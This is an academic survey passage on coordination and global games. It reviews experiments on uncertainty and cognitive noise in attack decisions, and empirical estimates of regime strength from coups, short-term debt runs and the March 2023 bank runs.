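### An uncertain number of players

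Ioannou and Makris (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, compared uncertainty about fundamentals with uncertainty about the number of players. In their main experiment, 220 students in Southampton each played once, online. Each had £12 and could pay a fee of £9 or £10, which would earn them a £12.50 prize if at least 16 players paid (15 with the higher fee). Paying the fee corresponds to attacking, and the cost c, the fee divided by the prize, is 0.72 or 0.80.

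In the baseline, everyone knew that there were 17 players, so θ was 0.94 or 0.88. In the global-game version, a hidden number determined both the prize and the number of payers needed. Every whole number from 5 to 95 was equally likely. The hidden number was 25, and subjects received private signals within 5 of it. In the third version, subjects knew the prize and the number of payers needed, but the number of players was random with a mean of 17. A picture of a roulette wheel showed them the odds.

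The theory predicts that nobody attacks when players receive private hints or when the number of players is random. In the baseline, 34 of 68 subjects attacked, and 31 of 68 did with private hints. Only 4 of 84 attacked when the number of players was random. Further sessions with an average of 4 or 19 players showed the same contrast between a known and a random number of players.

Ioannou and Makris conclude that uncertainty about the number of players affects behavior more than uncertainty about fundamentals, but the comparison is uneven. With a random number of players, the chance of reaching 16 was just under 0.72 even if everyone in the game paid, so paying lost slightly on average even then, and abstaining was best whatever the others did. In the global-game version, a subject with a typical signal could gain by paying if the others did too, and only a long chain of reasoning rules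 out paying. The experiment mostly shows that people avoid a bad bet when it is easy to recognize.

### After a failed attack

Angeletos and colleagues predict that surviving an attack makes a regime safer until new private information arrives. An experiment tested this with groups of 15 subjects, who played a two-stage version of the game. Subjects knew the normal prior and the accuracy of their signals. The critical range was 0 to 100, and the cost of attacking was 20, 50 or 60, with each cost applying for 20 rounds.

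In the first stage, subjects attacked more than the theory predicts. They also expected large attacks, which suggests that they were aggressive because of their beliefs about the others, not because they enjoyed attacking. As predicted, they became more cautious after a failed attack and more aggressive again after receiving new, more accurate signals. The cost of attacking mattered less than predicted. Attack sizes differed significantly between the lowest and highest costs, but not between either of these and the middle one.

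Of the experiments here, only this one required subjects to revise the distribution of θ, because survival rules out the weakest regimes. Unfortunately, subjects also learn from a failed attack that their opponents are less aggressive than they had thought. Either inference would make them hold back in the second stage.

### What a fixed distribution leaves open

None of these experiments changes the mean or spread of θ while holding the signals and payoffs fixed. Doing so would have revealed little in the Frankfurt, Barcelona and Norwegian experiments, because every θ in a wide range was equally likely and moving the ends of the range should have no effect.

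The two distributions differed slightly, with θ ranging from −0.17 to 1.17 in one experiment and from −0.33 to 1.33 in the other. With equally accurate private signals and a safe payoff of 20, the average cutoffs were 0.63 and 0.72. But the groups had 15 members in one case and ten in the other, and the first cutoff comes from experienced players in late rounds while the second comes from the first round. Cutting the number of attackers by 40 percent also narrowed the range of θ to between −0.1 and 0.7, but it changed the prize at every strength too.

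Szkup and Trevino's normal prior does affect the predicted cutoffs, so their experiment indirectly tests how subjects use the prior. If subjects had relied on it more as their signals became less accurate, they would have attacked more, but they didn't. However, signal accuracy also affects how well subjects can predict one another, which seems to be what mattered to them.

Banerjee and Maier (2016), in *Public Information Precision and Coordination Failure*, come closer to testing a change in the precision of the prior. They varied how detailed a public disclosure was and found that coordination failure was more likely when the disclosure was more detailed and precise. Public information works like a revision of the prior, so the result suggests that shared knowledge can hurt as well as help. However, a more detailed report also gives people more to interpret, and they may disagree about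 which part of it others will act on.

A cleaner test looks feasible. In the normal model with a cost of 0.5 and signal errors of 0.25, moving the mean of θ from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 0.63 to 0.37. Thresholds in the Frankfurt and Barcelona groups typically differed from their treatment average by about 0.07, so eight or nine groups for each mean should be enough to detect even half of the predicted effect. Existing experiments that changed the distribution of θ instead showed subjects θ itself.

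## Experiments that change the distribution itself

Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, tested whether the distribution of games affects how people play each one. Both players saw every payoff, and the experimenters varied only how widely one payoff ranged across rounds. This range changed how people played, though it shouldn't matter if the payoffs are common knowledge.

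### One game, two distributions

In each round, two randomly matched players choose whether to invest or abstain. Investing earns a player 63 points if the other player also invests and 47 if not. Abstaining earns θ points, and both players see θ.

Investing corresponds to attacking a regime that falls only if both players attack. θ is the payoff from abstaining rather than the strength of the regime, but a higher θ still makes attacking less attractive. Subtracting 47 from every payoff and dividing by 16 gives the attack game with a cost of c = (θ − 47)/16. When θ is between 47 and 63, it is an equilibrium for both players to attack and also for both to abstain. At θ = 55, the cost is one half.

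The subjects were 300 British residents on Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each played 300 rounds and never learned what a partner had chosen or how much a round had earned. θ came from a normal distribution with mean 55. Its variance was 20 for half the subjects (a standard deviation of about 4.5) and 400 for the others (a standard deviation of 20). Subjects learned about the distribution only by playing. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid £1 for every 20 points.

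Frydman and Nunnari compared the two groups' choices in rounds where θ was between 47 and 63, so that both groups faced the same games. They dropped the first 30 rounds, in which subjects were still getting used to the distribution, and choices that took less than half a second. This left 50,129 decisions, 36,580 of them from the group with narrow draws. They registered these rules before collecting the data.

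### What changed

In both groups, the share of subjects who invested fell smoothly as θ rose. With wide draws, each additional point reduced the chance of investing by 0.040. With narrow draws, the reduction was 0.022 larger, for a total of 0.062 (p < 0.001).

In the fitted lines, 83 percent of the narrow group and 78 percent of the wide group invested at θ = 51, compared with 34 and 46 percent at θ = 59. If two players choose independently, both invest at θ = 59 about 11 percent of the time in the narrow group and 22 percent in the wide group, although the game is identical. People who were used to a narrow distribution attacked more when the cost of attacking was low and less when it was high.

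Partners made the same choice 63.8 percent of the time in the narrow group and 60.5 percent in the wide group. The difference is statistically significant but small, given that two people tossing coins would match half of the time. The averages somewhat understate the difference because draws in the narrow group are more often close to 55, where matching is hardest. The gap grew moderately when Frydman and Nunnari controlled for θ.

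Woodford (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Cognitive Imprecision and Strategic Interaction* why the theory with common knowledge doesn't predict this pattern. For a given θ, the equilibria depend only on the payoffs, so the distribution of θ doesn't affect them. Players could switch from investing to abstaining at any θ between 47 and 63, but the switch would be abrupt. In the equilibrium where players randomize, they invest with probability (θ − 47)/16, which rises with θ, while the observed share who invest falls.

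### How a visible number becomes a private signal

Frydman and Nunnari attribute the results to cognitive noise, which is imprecision in how people mentally represent a number. Someone who sees "57" can repeat it without error, but deciding whether 57 is a lot or a little requires a sense of its size, and that sense is approximate. In 1967, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people asked to quickly pick the larger of two digits made more mistakes when the digits were closer together. If two players each have their own approximate sense of θ, θ is no longer common knowledge, and the game becomes a global game even though the experimenter gives the players no private information.

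Their second assumption is efficient coding, the hypothesis that people perceive values more precisely when those values come from a narrower distribution. Oprea and Woodford (2026) review this literature in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* and attribute many context effects to how brains allocate limited cognitive resources.

The model of efficient coding works as follows.

1. The brain converts θ into an internal quantity, m = ξ + ψθ, and adds a random error with standard deviation s. The slope ψ determines how far apart two nearby values of θ end up inside the brain.
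2. The average of m² can't exceed a fixed limit, Ω². Otherwise the brain could make ψ enormous, and the error would become irrelevant.
3. The brain chooses ξ and ψ to make its estimate of θ as accurate as possible. The best choice centers m on zero and uses the whole limit, which gives ψ = Ω/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of θ.
4. Converting the error back into units of θ means dividing it by ψ. The result is sσ/Ω, or ωσ, where ω = s/Ω.

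The error in the private signal is therefore proportional to the spread of the distribution. The internal scale has a fixed length, so if it covers a range four times as wide, each unit of the range gets a quarter of the space. Frydman and Nunnari show that the best ψ is the same whether the brain maximizes the information it retains about θ or its expected earnings in the game.

If players invest whenever their signal is below 55, the chance of investing at a given θ is

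Φ((55 − θ)/(ωσ)).

Their estimate of ω is 1.057, which implies errors of about 4.7 points with narrow draws and 21 points with wide draws. At θ = 50, the chance of investing is then 86 percent in the narrow group and 59 percent in the wide group.

A global game also requires players to know that others perceive θ imprecisely. In a test of this, another 300 subjects had to decide quickly whether numbers were above or below 55, with no game involved. They made more mistakes on numbers near 55, and more with wide draws than with narrow ones. They also expected others to make more mistakes on 54 than on 47. Those who had seen wide draws expected more mistakes from others than those who had seen narrow draws, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.048).

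### Why both distributions have the same mean

In the normal model of the attack game, the spread of the prior matters partly because it determines how strongly the prior mean pulls on agents' estimates. Frydman and Nunnari removed this effect by setting the mean at 55, the predicted threshold. A player with a signal of 55 then estimates θ at 55, however much weight the signal gets. The other player is equally likely to have a higher or lower signal, so investing also pays 55 on average. The player is therefore indifferent, so 55 is an equilibrium threshold for any spread and any amount of noise.

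If the mean were 53, the spread would also change the threshold. With ω = 0.5, the same model gives a signal cutoff of 58.2 for narrow draws and 55.8 for wide ones. Differences between the groups could then reflect either the mean's effect on the threshold or the precision of perception.

With the mean at 55, a change in the prior alone should not affect behavior, because if signal errors were the same size in both groups, a signal would be equally likely to fall below 55 in either group at each θ. Frydman and Nunnari conclude that the precision of perception must have changed. Their design does not test the effect of the mean, so nobody has yet tested in this way whether people attack a given regime more when it comes from a group with a poor reputation.

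### Two rival models

Quantal response equilibrium is the most common model of random behavior in games. Players know the payoffs exactly and have correct beliefs about how often others choose each action, but they don't always choose the better action. They choose it more often the larger its advantage. In this game, the probability of investing, p, has to satisfy

p = Φ((47 + 16p − θ)/(√2·σ_Q)),

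where σ_Q is the size of the random disturbance to each payoff. The expected payoff from investing is 47 + 16p, so the formula compares it with θ and adds noise.

The level-k model, described earlier for the Norwegian experiment, assumes that people reason only a few steps ahead. Here level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players expect a random partner, so investing is worth 55 and they invest if θ is below 55. Level-2 players, who expect a level-1 partner, use the same cutoff, and so do all higher levels. The only free parameter is the share of level-0 players.

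The distribution of θ plays no role in either model. Frydman and Nunnari fitted one parameter per model to all the data, including rounds with θ below 47 or above 63.

| Model | Fitted parameter | Log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive noise | ω = 1.057 | −40,269 |
| Level-k | 41.8 percent level-0 players | −40,971 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | σ_Q = 12.6 | −41,256 |

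The cognitive noise model fits best, but averaged over about 80,000 decisions, it gave each observed choice a probability only about 1 percent higher than the other two models did. The level-k model predicts that 79 percent invest at any θ below 55 and 21 percent at any θ above 55, which is clearly wrong in detail. Either of the other models would fit better if its parameter could differ between the groups, but Frydman and Nunnari don't allow this because neither theory gives a reason for such a difference.

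The rival models also differ in when the noise arises. In a quantal response equilibrium, it arises after players have understood the game, whereas cognitive noise arises earlier, when they take in the payoffs. Woodford illustrates the difference with a game in which many players each pick a number and want it to be close to both a published number s and the average choice. With late noise, individual choices scatter around s, but their average follows s exactly. With early noise, the average moves less than s, because players don't fully trust their sense of s and don't expect others to react fully either. The more they care about matching the average, the less it moves. Suppose that s and the errors in perceiving it have the same variance. If s rises by 3, the average choice rises by 1 when players care equally about both goals, and by only 0.5 when they care four times as much about matching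 the average as about matching s.

### Does noise grow in proportion to the spread?

A single value of ω can't fit both groups well. The predictions in the table are calculations from the formula with ω = 1.057.

| | Narrow draws | Wide draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in the chance of investing per point of θ, predicted | 0.068 | 0.019 |
| Fall in the chance of investing per point of θ, observed | 0.062 | 0.040 |
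| Pairs making the same choice, predicted | 64 percent | 52 percent |
| Pairs making the same choice, observed | 63.8 percent | 60.5 percent |

The model's predictions are close to the observed behavior for narrow draws, but people with wide draws were about twice as sensitive to θ as it predicts. The model predicts a gap in coordination of 12 percentage points, but the observed gap is about 3. The slopes suggest that the standard deviation of the noise was roughly 5 points with narrow draws and 9 with wide ones, so it grew by a factor of about 1.7 while the spread of θ grew by a factor of 4.5.

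The data thus support the claim that people respond more precisely to θ when it varies less, but not the claim that their errors are proportional to its spread. One possible reason is that adaptation takes time. The difference between the slopes was 0.018 in rounds 31 to 80 and 0.024 in the last 50 rounds, and Frydman and Nunnari mention earlier work in which full adaptation took about 200 rounds. But the effect would be the same if part of the noise didn't depend on the distribution.

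### Playing against a computer

Some of the randomness may come from players' uncertainty about whether their partner is rational, or which equilibrium the partner has in mind, rather than from how they perceive θ. To separate the two sources, Frydman and Nunnari had 100 new subjects play against a computer, with the wide distribution. The subjects knew that the computer would invest if and only if θ was below 55, so their best choice was to do the same.

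When θ was between 47 and 63 (excluding 55), 31.8 percent of choices in the original wide group were on the wrong side of the threshold, compared with 15.2 percent against the computer. Frydman and Nunnari conclude that about half of the noise comes from imprecise perception of θ and the rest from uncertainty about the other player.

It is doubtful that an imprecise sense of θ caused all the remaining errors, because they would then be very common next to the threshold of 55 and rare farther away. Normally distributed misperceptions of θ large enough to produce 15 percent wrong choices on average would produce about 39 percent at 54 and 56, and under 2 percent at 47 and 63. The fitted lines for the computer experiment give 17 to 20 percent next to the threshold and 12 to 13 percent eight points away.

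Errors were also common where the choice was obvious. Over all values of θ, 11.8 percent of choices were wrong against the computer and 17.7 percent against people. Since about a third of the draws fall between 47 and 63, roughly 10 percent of choices outside that range must have been wrong against either opponent. Subjects who abstained for 20 points when investing guaranteed at least 47 probably did not misjudge the size of the 20-point payoff. These errors look more like lapses of attention, which would not be surprising, because an 8-point mistake had a 1 in 300 chance of losing a subject 40 pence.

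If about 10 percent of choices were lapses throughout, imprecise perception would explain only about 5 of the original 32 percentage points. But lapses can't be the whole explanation. Against the computer, 78 percent of subjects made more errors when θ was within 4 points of 55 than when it was farther away. Subjects in the main experiment also took longest to decide when θ was at or next to 55, and longer with wide draws than with narrow ones at the same θ. Both results suggest that comparing θ with 55 took some effort, which depended on the distribution.

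### When the fitted model has three thresholds

Frydman and Nunnari present cognitive noise as the reason why the game has a unique equilibrium. But it guarantees one only if the noise is small enough, and at their own estimate it isn't. For a threshold k to be an equilibrium, a player whose signal is exactly k must be indifferent:

55 + (k − 55)/(1 + ω²) = 47 + 16·Φ( ω(k − 55) / (σ√((1 + ω²)(2 + ω²))) ).

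The left side is this player's estimate of θ, which is the payoff from abstaining. The right side is the expected payoff from investing when the other player also uses k. One solution is always k = 55. According to the paper's Proposition 4, it is the only one if

ω√(1 + ω²)/√(2 + ω²) < √(2π)·σ/16.

With ω = 1.057, the left side is 0.87, and the right side is 3.13 for wide draws but 0.70 for narrow ones. Solving the indifference condition for the narrow group gives three thresholds, near 42, 55 and 68. These figures were calculated from the paper's formula and don't appear in the paper. At θ = 55, nearly everyone invests if both players use the threshold of 68, and almost nobody does if both use 42.

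The threshold of 55 is also unstable in this case. If one player raised their threshold slightly, the other's best response would be to raise theirs by about 1.12 times as much, and both thresholds would drift toward 68. The cognitive noise model therefore doesn't explain why people in the narrow group would settle near 55.

Frydman and Nunnari acknowledge in a footnote that a large ω can produce several equilibria, and write that they then score each choice by the threshold that fits it worst. At ω = 1.057, this would make the likelihood for the narrow group many times worse than the figure they report for both groups together, so the estimate seems to use a threshold of 55 throughout.

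The problem would disappear if cognitive noise were smaller than estimated, which is plausible because the estimate of ω also reflects lapses and uncertainty about partners. For the narrow group, any ω below about 0.88 gives a single threshold. Frydman and Nunnari illustrate their predictions with ω = 0.85, just below this limit.

The earlier result that a precise prior can bring back multiple equilibria still holds under efficient coding, whatever the value of ω. In the normal model, uniqueness requires private errors to shrink in proportion to the variance of the prior, but efficient coding shrinks them only in proportion to its standard deviation. If the standard deviation falls to a tenth, the errors also fall to a tenth, when they would need to fall to a hundredth. At ω = 1.057, there are several equilibria once the standard deviation of θ is below about 5.6 points.

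### Choosing what to notice

Rational inattention, a theory developed by Christopher Sims, is another explanation for imprecise decisions. People choose what to learn about θ, and their payoff falls as their signal reduces their uncertainty by more, as measured by mutual information. In this game, a player needs to know only whether θ is above or below the threshold, so the best signal has just two values. Ming Yang showed in 2015 that this brings back multiple equilibria, because players can distinguish values just above any threshold they expect others to use from values just below it.

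Mutual information doesn't depend on how far apart two values are, so telling 54 from 56 is no harder than telling 20 from 90. Stephen Morris and Yang showed in 2022 that uniqueness returns if perfect discrimination is infeasible, meaning that the chance of each signal must vary continuously with θ. Benjamin Hébert and Woodford proposed information costs with this property, partly based on perception experiments.

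Frydman and Nunnari's results fit this second kind of cost better. With the standard cost, the share of people who invest should drop abruptly at some threshold, and the spread of θ should not affect the share at a given θ. In the data, the share fell smoothly, and it fell more steeply when θ was drawn from a narrower range. But a smooth average doesn't rule out sharp individual thresholds. If those thresholds differ, with some people stopping at 50 and others at 60, the average still falls gradually.

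An experiment by Maxim Goryunov and Alexandros Rigos, described in the July 2023 version of Frydman and Nunnari's paper, tested perfect discrimination more directly. The position of a dot on a screen represented the state. Subjects couldn't judge the position exactly, which gave them natural private noise. Some could also see which side of a line the dot was on, so their choices could jump sharply at the line. In theory, this allows several equilibria, but the two groups behaved much the same. Frydman and Nunnari suggest that people make errors in working out the value of each option even when they can see the state clearly.

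Aridor, Azeredo da Silveira and Woodford (2024), in *Information-Constrained Coordination of Economic Behavior*, fitted a different model to Frydman and Nunnari's data. Their model is based on the variational autoencoder, a machine-learning system that learns to compress data into a small number of internal categories. One part of the model assigns each θ to a category, with some randomness, and the other describes the values that each category usually stands for. Training adjusts both parts to agree with each other and to increase the player's earnings.

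These two goals conflict. The model allows a sharp boundary between categories at the threshold, which would earn the most. But the descriptions can take only certain simple forms, which may match blurred categories better than sharp ones. The best compromise can therefore be to blur the categories, so that investing declines smoothly, and more gradually when the draws are widely spread.

Aridor and colleagues point out that Frydman and Nunnari assume the same precision at every θ, which rules out sharp distinctions. Aridor and colleagues derive this imprecision from their model, which also describes how people adjust when the distribution changes. They use it to explain an experiment by Jasmina Arifovic and others in which players' behavior depended on the games they had played before. This explanation requires more assumptions, since the result depends on which forms the descriptions can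 take and how much weight earnings get.

### Practice as an explanation

Subjects in the narrow group may simply have had more practice with difficult games. Each contributed about 244 usable rounds with θ between 47 and 63, compared with about 90 per subject in the wide group.

Most theories of learning don't apply because subjects received no feedback. But people can improve by thinking about a game repeatedly, and Frydman and Nunnari cite a guessing game in which players moved toward the equilibrium without learning the results. They therefore compared the groups in rounds where subjects had already seen the same θ three times, then four, five and six times. In every comparison, the slope was still 0.017 to 0.019 steeper in the narrow group, nearly the full difference of 0.022.

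This rules out practice with one particular number as the explanation, but practice probably carries over to other numbers. Someone who has decided what to do at 54 and 57 has less to work out at 56. By the time subjects in the wide group had met a given θ six times, they had played far more rounds in total, but most of those games had an obvious answer. A better test would give both groups the same number of difficult games and add extreme games for only one group.

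Frydman and Nunnari suggest another test of the theory: increasing cognitive noise directly by putting players under time pressure. This should push the share who invest toward one half at every θ and so make coordination less common.

### Public announcements

Frydman and Nunnari's claim about public signals has the largest consequences for regime change. In the standard theory, a precise public signal, such as a central bank announcement or a market price, can restore multiple equilibria. Frydman and Nunnari argue that people perceive the same signal differently. If each person perceives it with a private error, it becomes a set of private signals and can't serve as a coordination device.

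In principle, very small errors are enough for this, as in a global game, but they have to be small relative to the spread of what people expect beforehand. If everyone already has a good idea of what the central bank will announce, the argument can fail, as it does for the narrow group at the estimated level of noise.

Frydman and Nunnari cite two earlier experiments in support. In the Frankfurt and Barcelona sessions, thresholds were similar whether θ was public or private. In Szkup and Trevino's sessions with a known θ, all subjects used cutoffs, although common knowledge of θ doesn't require this. The second experiment supports them only in part, because most of its subjects chose the cutoff that was best for both players, while a small amount of cognitive noise should have led them to the risk-dominant one. In Frydman and Nunnari's own data, subjects leaned only slightly toward the efficient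 cutoff. The fitted lines cross one half at about 56 with narrow draws and 58 with wide ones, compared with a prediction of 55 and an efficient cutoff of 63.

None of these experiments varies a public signal while measuring how differently people perceive it. The claim also seems more plausible for some announcements than for others. When the Riksbank raised its overnight rate to 500 percent, traders almost certainly agreed that the rate was high, but they could easily have disagreed about what it implied for the krona. Those who doubted that others would interpret it as they did had the kind of private uncertainty the theory requires.

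## Estimating regime strength from real events

Outside the laboratory, nobody observes a regime's strength, θ. From an attack of size A, researchers can infer only that θ was at most A if the regime fell, or above A if it survived. Often they don't know A either, only which regimes were attacked and which of those fell. Many different distributions of strength fit the same record.

Baker and colleagues narrow the possibilities by linking regime strength to things researchers can measure, such as a country's income and its efforts to prevent coups. They turn the attack game into a statistical model of coups and estimate it on seven decades of data.

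### Desirability and feasibility

The model treats each country in each year as a separate game with two stages.

1. Potential participants, who may be officers, politicians or ordinary citizens, learn the benefit b of a successful coup. If b is zero or less, nobody tries. If it is positive, an attempt occurs.
2. They then play the attack game. Each participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Strength θ is normal with mean z, and everyone has a private signal of it.

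Dividing the payoffs by 1 + b gives the standard game with a cost of c = 1/(1 + b). If participants stand to gain as much as they could lose, c is 0.5, and if they stand to gain only a quarter of what they could lose, c is 0.8.

The benefit b measures how desirable a coup is, and z measures how feasible it is. Baker and colleagues make each a weighted sum of a country's characteristics. They add a random term with a standard deviation of 1 to b, and they assume that regime strength θ has a standard deviation of 1 around z. The probability of an attempt is the probability that b is positive. The probability of success is the probability that θ is at most θ*, where θ* comes from the threshold equation of the normal model.

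A characteristic such as income might affect both desirability and feasibility, so the model needs a way to separate the two effects. It does this partly through the rule that only b determines whether an attempt occurs, and partly through an exclusion restriction, which lets a variable affect one quantity but not the other. Baker and colleagues assume that coup-proofing, the institutional arrangements that protect a government from coups, changes a regime's strength but not the benefits plotters would gain. When they dropped this restriction, the estimated effect of coup-proofing on benefits was close to zero and the other estimates barely changed.

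The rule about attempts is harder to accept. Plotters who think a regime is strong usually don't attack it, so the regimes that face attempts are probably weaker than the others. The estimates of z would then describe only the regimes that somebody chose to attack.

### Exact signals or noisy ones

Baker and colleagues estimate two versions of the model. In the simple version, signals are almost exact, so θ* = 1 − c = b/(1 + b). Everyone joins a coup if the regime's strength is below this threshold, and nobody joins if it is above. This is hard to reconcile with the data, because 55 percent of recorded coups failed. A failed coup in this version has no participants, so nobody would have recorded it.

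The full version also estimates σ, the standard deviation of the errors in private signals, which requires some information about the size of each attack. No data set gives participation rates, so Baker and colleagues use labels, assuming that fewer than 10 percent of potential participants joined a coup labeled a conspiracy and more than 90 percent joined one labeled popular. If signals were nearly exact, large attacks would always succeed and small ones would always fail, so they can estimate σ from the exceptions.

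Simulated maximum likelihood estimates both versions by searching for the weights that make the observed history most probable. Since nobody observes b, the computer draws 100 or 200 positive values for each attempt and averages the resulting probabilities. In the full version, it also finds θ* for every draw. It starts with a guess, puts it into the right-hand side of the threshold equation, and repeats this with each result until the value stops changing.

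### Coups since 1950

The data come from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry of successful and failed coups. Baker and colleagues use about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, or 10,764 country-years. Coup activity occurred in 839 of them, and 376 of those coups succeeded.

| Attack size | Failed | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak (conspiracy) | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
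| Strong (popular) | 11 | 71 |

The zero probably comes from the registry's categories. The Cline Center classifies outcomes as realized coups, unrealized attempts and thwarted conspiracies, so a conspiracy in this sense can't succeed. A plot that the police discovered in advance isn't an attack with low participation, and counting it as one removes half of the exceptions that are supposed to reveal the noise.

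After dropping country-years with missing information, Baker and colleagues have a sample of 5,076 country-years with 398 coups. Higher income, faster growth, an older political system and more democracy all reduce the benefit of a coup, and in a smaller sample protests raise it. The estimates for strength are much less precise because only the 398 coups provide information about it. Regimes appear stronger where the population grows faster, which Baker and colleagues don't explain. They appear weaker where there is more coup-proofing. Baker and colleagues suggest that weakness leads to coup-proofing, since governments in danger have the most reason to protect themselves.

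The full version fits the basic record poorly. Without country characteristics, its estimate of mean strength is 0.07. With a standard deviation of 1, about 47 percent of regimes would then have a strength of zero or less and fall to any attempt, already more than the 45 percent of coups that succeeded. Adding the regimes that fall because enough people join raises the predicted success rate to about 59 percent. The estimates also imply that about 8 percent of coups succeed with under 10 percent participation, compared with none in the data. The predicted percentages are calculated from the published estimates and don't appear in the paper. The simple version, with a mean strength of 0.40, reproduces the success rate.

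### Fewer attempts, similar success rates

Coup attempts have become rarer, but the share that succeeds has changed little. Baker and colleagues list possible reasons, including stronger regimes, weaker incentives, and changes in information or in how people coordinate. In the simple model with only a time trend, a country's chance of an attempt falls from about 10 percent in 1950 to under 6 percent in 2021. The decline comes from falling benefits, and the trend in regime strength is too small to distinguish from zero.

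In the model, falling benefits would leave the success rate almost unchanged. Attempts occur only when b is positive, so a general decline in benefits mostly removes attempts that were barely worthwhile. The average benefit among the remaining attempts falls only slightly, and so does the threshold. If regime strength had stayed the same, the decline in benefits since 1950 would have lowered the success rate by less than 1 percentage point.

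However, the model rules out stronger regimes as an explanation for the drop in attempts, because it assumes that strength has no effect on whether an attempt occurs. If plotters instead have some idea of a regime's strength and avoid strong ones, there will be fewer attempts as regimes become stronger. The success rate may hardly change, though, because plotters still choose targets they have a reasonable chance of toppling. The data on attempts and outcomes fit this explanation too.

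With controls for income, democracy and other characteristics, the simple version also finds that regimes have become considerably stronger over time. In the full version, this trend is no longer significant, and the preferred estimates instead show the noise in private signals more than doubling between 1950 and 2021. It would be surprising if potential plotters knew so much less about their governments now than in 1950.

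### Alternative histories

Baker and colleagues use the preferred full version of the model to ask how history would have differed if one characteristic had been one standard deviation higher in every country.

| | Failed coups | Successful coups | All coups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 225 | 173 | 398 |
| More democracy | 207 | 163 | 370 |
| More coup-proofing | 198 | 200 | 398 |
| More reliable information | 225 | 173 | 398 |

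More democracy lowers the benefit of a coup and so prevents about 7 percent of coups. Coup-proofing affects only a regime's strength, so it can't change the number of attempts. The 15 percent rise in successful coups with more coup-proofing doesn't mean governments should stop protecting themselves. If coup-proofing is a symptom of weakness, adding more of it wouldn't make a regime weaker.

More reliable information makes signals more accurate but changes almost nothing else except the number of strong coups that fail, which drops from three to about one. Three events are very little evidence, and the estimated effect of information on the noise in signals is no longer statistically significant when Baker and colleagues define weak attacks as those with below 20 percent participation and strong attacks as those with above 80 percent.

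### Spread or noise?

θ is a share of potential participants, so its units are fixed. Setting its standard deviation to 1 is therefore an empirical assumption that determines how often coordination matters. In many statistical models, the same choice is harmless because the hidden quantity's units are arbitrary.

In the simple version without country characteristics, mean strength is 0.40 and about 38 percent of regimes are in the critical range, where a coup's success depends on how many people join. If the standard deviation were 0.25 instead, a mean of about 0.31 would produce the same frequency of attempts and the same success rate, but 89 percent of regimes would be in the critical range. Country characteristics could in principle help distinguish these cases, because a higher benefit raises the threshold, and this increases the success rate more when strengths are close together. But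 Baker and colleagues fix the standard deviation in advance, so they don't use this information.

The estimate of the noise, σ, has the same problem. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that σ has meaning only relative to the spread of strengths. They estimate it at 1.02 without country characteristics, so signal errors are about as large as the spread. When strengths have a standard deviation of 1, the uniqueness condition limits σ to about 2.5, and they note that their estimates are well below this. But with errors as large as the spread, the condition fails whenever the standard deviation of strengths is below about 0.4. It would fail if strengths and errors both had a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the earlier example with three thresholds.

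The estimates therefore aren't evidence that coups have a unique equilibrium. The method has to assume uniqueness, because with several equilibrium thresholds the model doesn't assign a single probability to each outcome.

### Runs on short-term debt

Market prices can provide information about strength that the coup data lack. Schroth, Suarez and Taylor (2014), in *Dynamic debt runs and financial fragility*, studied conduits, investment vehicles that banks set up to buy assets such as car loans and trade receivables. Conduits paid for these assets by selling short-term debt and replacing it as it matured. Between August and December 2007, this debt fell by $370 billion in the United States, or about a third.

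In their model, all creditors see the value of the conduit's assets, so there are no private signals. The loans mature at different times. A creditor whose loan matures today has to consider whether the others will renew when their loans mature, and stops lending when the conduit's debt reaches a certain percentage of its assets. This percentage, the leverage threshold, plays the role of θ*.

Conduits didn't publish their leverage, but the interest they paid rose with it, so Schroth and colleagues could infer how close each conduit was to the threshold. This works only for conduits in trouble. In early 2007 nearly all conduits paid almost no premium over the safe rate, which indicates that their leverage was low but not how low. As with coups, the data provide little information about regimes that nobody was about to attack.

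The estimation sets four parameters to match 13 statistics from 281 conduits, such as how often a conduit recovered from a run. The estimated leverage threshold is 92 percent for conduits with weak guarantees from their banks and 97 percent for those with strong guarantees. Rough figures from rating reports, which the estimation didn't use, put the leverage of 11 conduits with weak guarantees at 92 to 94 percent before the runs.

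Small changes in a conduit's position near the threshold have large effects. If its assets would sell for 92.9 percent of their value in a default instead of 92.0 percent, the chance of a run within three months falls from 70 to 39 percent. Lowering leverage by 1 percent has about the same effect, while asset volatility would have to fall by 40 percent to achieve it. Volatility is the closest thing in this model to the spread of the prior, since it determines how far strength may move, and it matters much less here than the current level of strength.

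The model reproduces 73 percent of the fall in debt, although the estimation didn't use debt amounts. But a formal test rejects the model for both groups of conduits, and it predicts too many runs among conduits with strong guarantees. Schroth and colleagues write that their method assumes the model is true, so it can't show that coordination caused the decline.

### Runs on banks in March 2023

The size of an attack is sometimes observable. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential records of payments between American banks, which show money leaving a bank within the day. They counted a run when a bank's net outflow was more than five standard deviations above its usual level. By this measure, 22 banks suffered a run between 9 and 14 March 2023, although only two banks failed in that period. The typical bank with a run lost deposits worth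 about 4 percent of its assets in a week. Surviving such a loss shows only that a bank could withstand an attack of that size. The banks survived largely by borrowing, so part of their strength came from lenders who stepped in during the run.

Weak banks were more likely to suffer runs. The 22 banks that had runs held less capital and more deposits above the insurance limit than the other 602 in the comparison. But balance sheets predicted runs only moderately well. The average predicted probability of a run was 10.9 percent for banks that had one and 3.3 percent for banks that didn't. Of the banks without a run, 37 were in the worst tenth on at least two of four measures of weakness, while nine of the 22 banks with runs were not in the worst tenth on any. The weak banks that escaped a run didn't have unusual outflows.

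Cipriani and colleagues call the unexplained part largely a "sun spot outcome", which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. In a global game with accurate signals, banks just above the threshold have almost no outflows and banks just below it have very large ones. θ also includes things that don't appear on a balance sheet, such as how loyal the depositors are. A unique equilibrium with hidden differences in strength could therefore produce the same pattern.

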